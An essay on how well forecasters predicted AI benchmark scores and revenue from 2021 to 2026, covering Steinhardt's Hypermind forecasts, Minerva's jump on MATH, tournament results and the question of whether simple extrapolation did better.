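Since 2021, forecasters have made numerical predictions of AI performance. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had released. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares their predictions for June 2022 with the results.

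| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool programs) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The results on MATH and MMLU were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain the miss on MMLU but not the one on MATH. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought the MATH result of 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

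Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50% in a single jump. Google released it on 30 June 2022, the date for which the forecasters had been asked to predict the record. Their forecast was 12.7%, which would have been too high if the date had been one day earlier.

AI Impacts' formula can't measure this jump because the record had hardly moved since the benchmark appeared, leaving no earlier pace for comparison. The forecasts give a rough measure instead. The Hypermind forecasters expected a score just over 50% in 2025, so Minerva was about three years ahead of their forecast. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected so much. He also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong track record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast, and it gave only about a one in four chance of exceeding 50.3% by 2026.

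The forecasters could have allowed for a leap of this size, even though nobody could have known Minerva's release date. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed to Lambada, an earlier language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. When few people have tried a new benchmark, very low scores are weak evidence that it will stay hard.

### Forecasts after the jump

A year later, the record on MATH was 69.6%, about what the better forecasters had predicted. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that this result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, close to the median, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did.

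The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH this time but badly underestimated MMLU again. They had underestimated a fast trend, which explains the error without a surprise release. Steinhardt had pointed out in advance that their median forecast of 72.5% was below the 74.2% he expected from simply combining the strengths of two existing models.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI. Some were experts in the relevant field, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong forecasting record. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that scores on the MATH benchmark would exceed 55% in 2024. Many had apparently not noticed Minerva, a model that had already scored 50%. They raised their forecasts in the final round, but not by enough.

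Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what later happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

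The experts were less wrong, but on average they too gave these outcomes only a one in four chance. The errors in the first three rows were mainly underestimates of a fast trend, since the big step on MATH had come before the final round. The Olympiad result is harder to classify because reasoning models appeared between the forecasts and the result. They brought both a small jump and a lasting rise in the pace of progress, and a yes-or-no question can't separate their effects.

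The forecasters who were surprised by AI's progress greatly overestimated progress in green technology, so their surprise did not come from a general habit of underestimating technology. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

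Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. The newsletter AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores their forecasts.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | After o3 | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
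| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high, but this may not mean that forecasters had learned to foresee jumps. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and in that period OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Anyone who answered after the announcement already knew about this jump and only had to judge what would follow.

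The respondents were also unusual. AI Digest found them mostly through its newsletter and on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were forecasting only a year ahead. Their better results therefore don't show that forecasters in general had improved since 2022.

Even this group badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point, but Epoch AI calculates that even a correct one would have produced only $19.2 billion with the threefold growth that the bolder respondents assumed. Revenue had grown almost fivefold. The acceleration was spread over a year, and no single event caused it.

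People who expected very rapid progress have also checked their own forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and improving very quickly as a result. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts progress at 0.66 or 1.04 times the predicted pace, depending on which of two forecasts it compares with the results. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but AI had sped up research less than predicted.

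It is too early to judge most forecasts for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces a new survey covering scores, revenue, research speed-up and public opinion, mostly as of the end of the year. *Hurtling through 2026* checked another set of predictions during the year. One that still held was that AI would not match a top human player with 50 hours of practice at the card game Slay the Spire 2. In a related test, agents won six of ten games on an easy setting but lost all 21 on a harder one.

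Opinions about the longer term have swung more than forecasts of scores. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts that the expected arrival of very advanced AI moved closer after the first reasoning models and further away during 2025, and that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to expect an explosion of progress. It says that AI became a bit more useful every month throughout this period.

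### Whether simple extrapolation did better

By October 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

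This is a good result for extrapolation, but it covers all 38 questions, including those on nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy. Many were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen, and simple rules are hard to beat on such questions. Assuming no change would have been a terrible forecast for MATH. The published summary does not include separate results for the trend rule on the AI questions.

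Extending the existing trend seems to have been a better guide in some cases than in others. Epoch AI thinks forecasts for Cybench in 2025 were low partly because people expected the tasks to be hard, or thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores, instead of extending the trend. For AI revenue, the trend was too low because growth had sped up. For MATH in 2021 and 2022, assuming that scores would stay at 7% would have underestimated Minerva's result by even more than the forecasters did.

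Extrapolation works best when a benchmark already has a run of rising scores. It can't predict a jump, and after one it becomes accurate again only if the forecaster recognises the break and starts a new trend. In Epoch AI's tests on data since 2023, for example, a separate, steeper line for reasoning models predicted later scores better than a single straight line did on most measures.

Steinhardt based his successful forecast for 2023 on a trend and a list of improvements he expected, such as larger models and better ways of prompting them. He estimated how many points each would add. He later found that most of them had happened, although he had forgotten that larger models would also be trained on more data. He could make such a list in 2022 because Minerva's results had shown that language models could solve these problems. In 2021, when the best score was 7%, even specialists had little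 to put on such a list.
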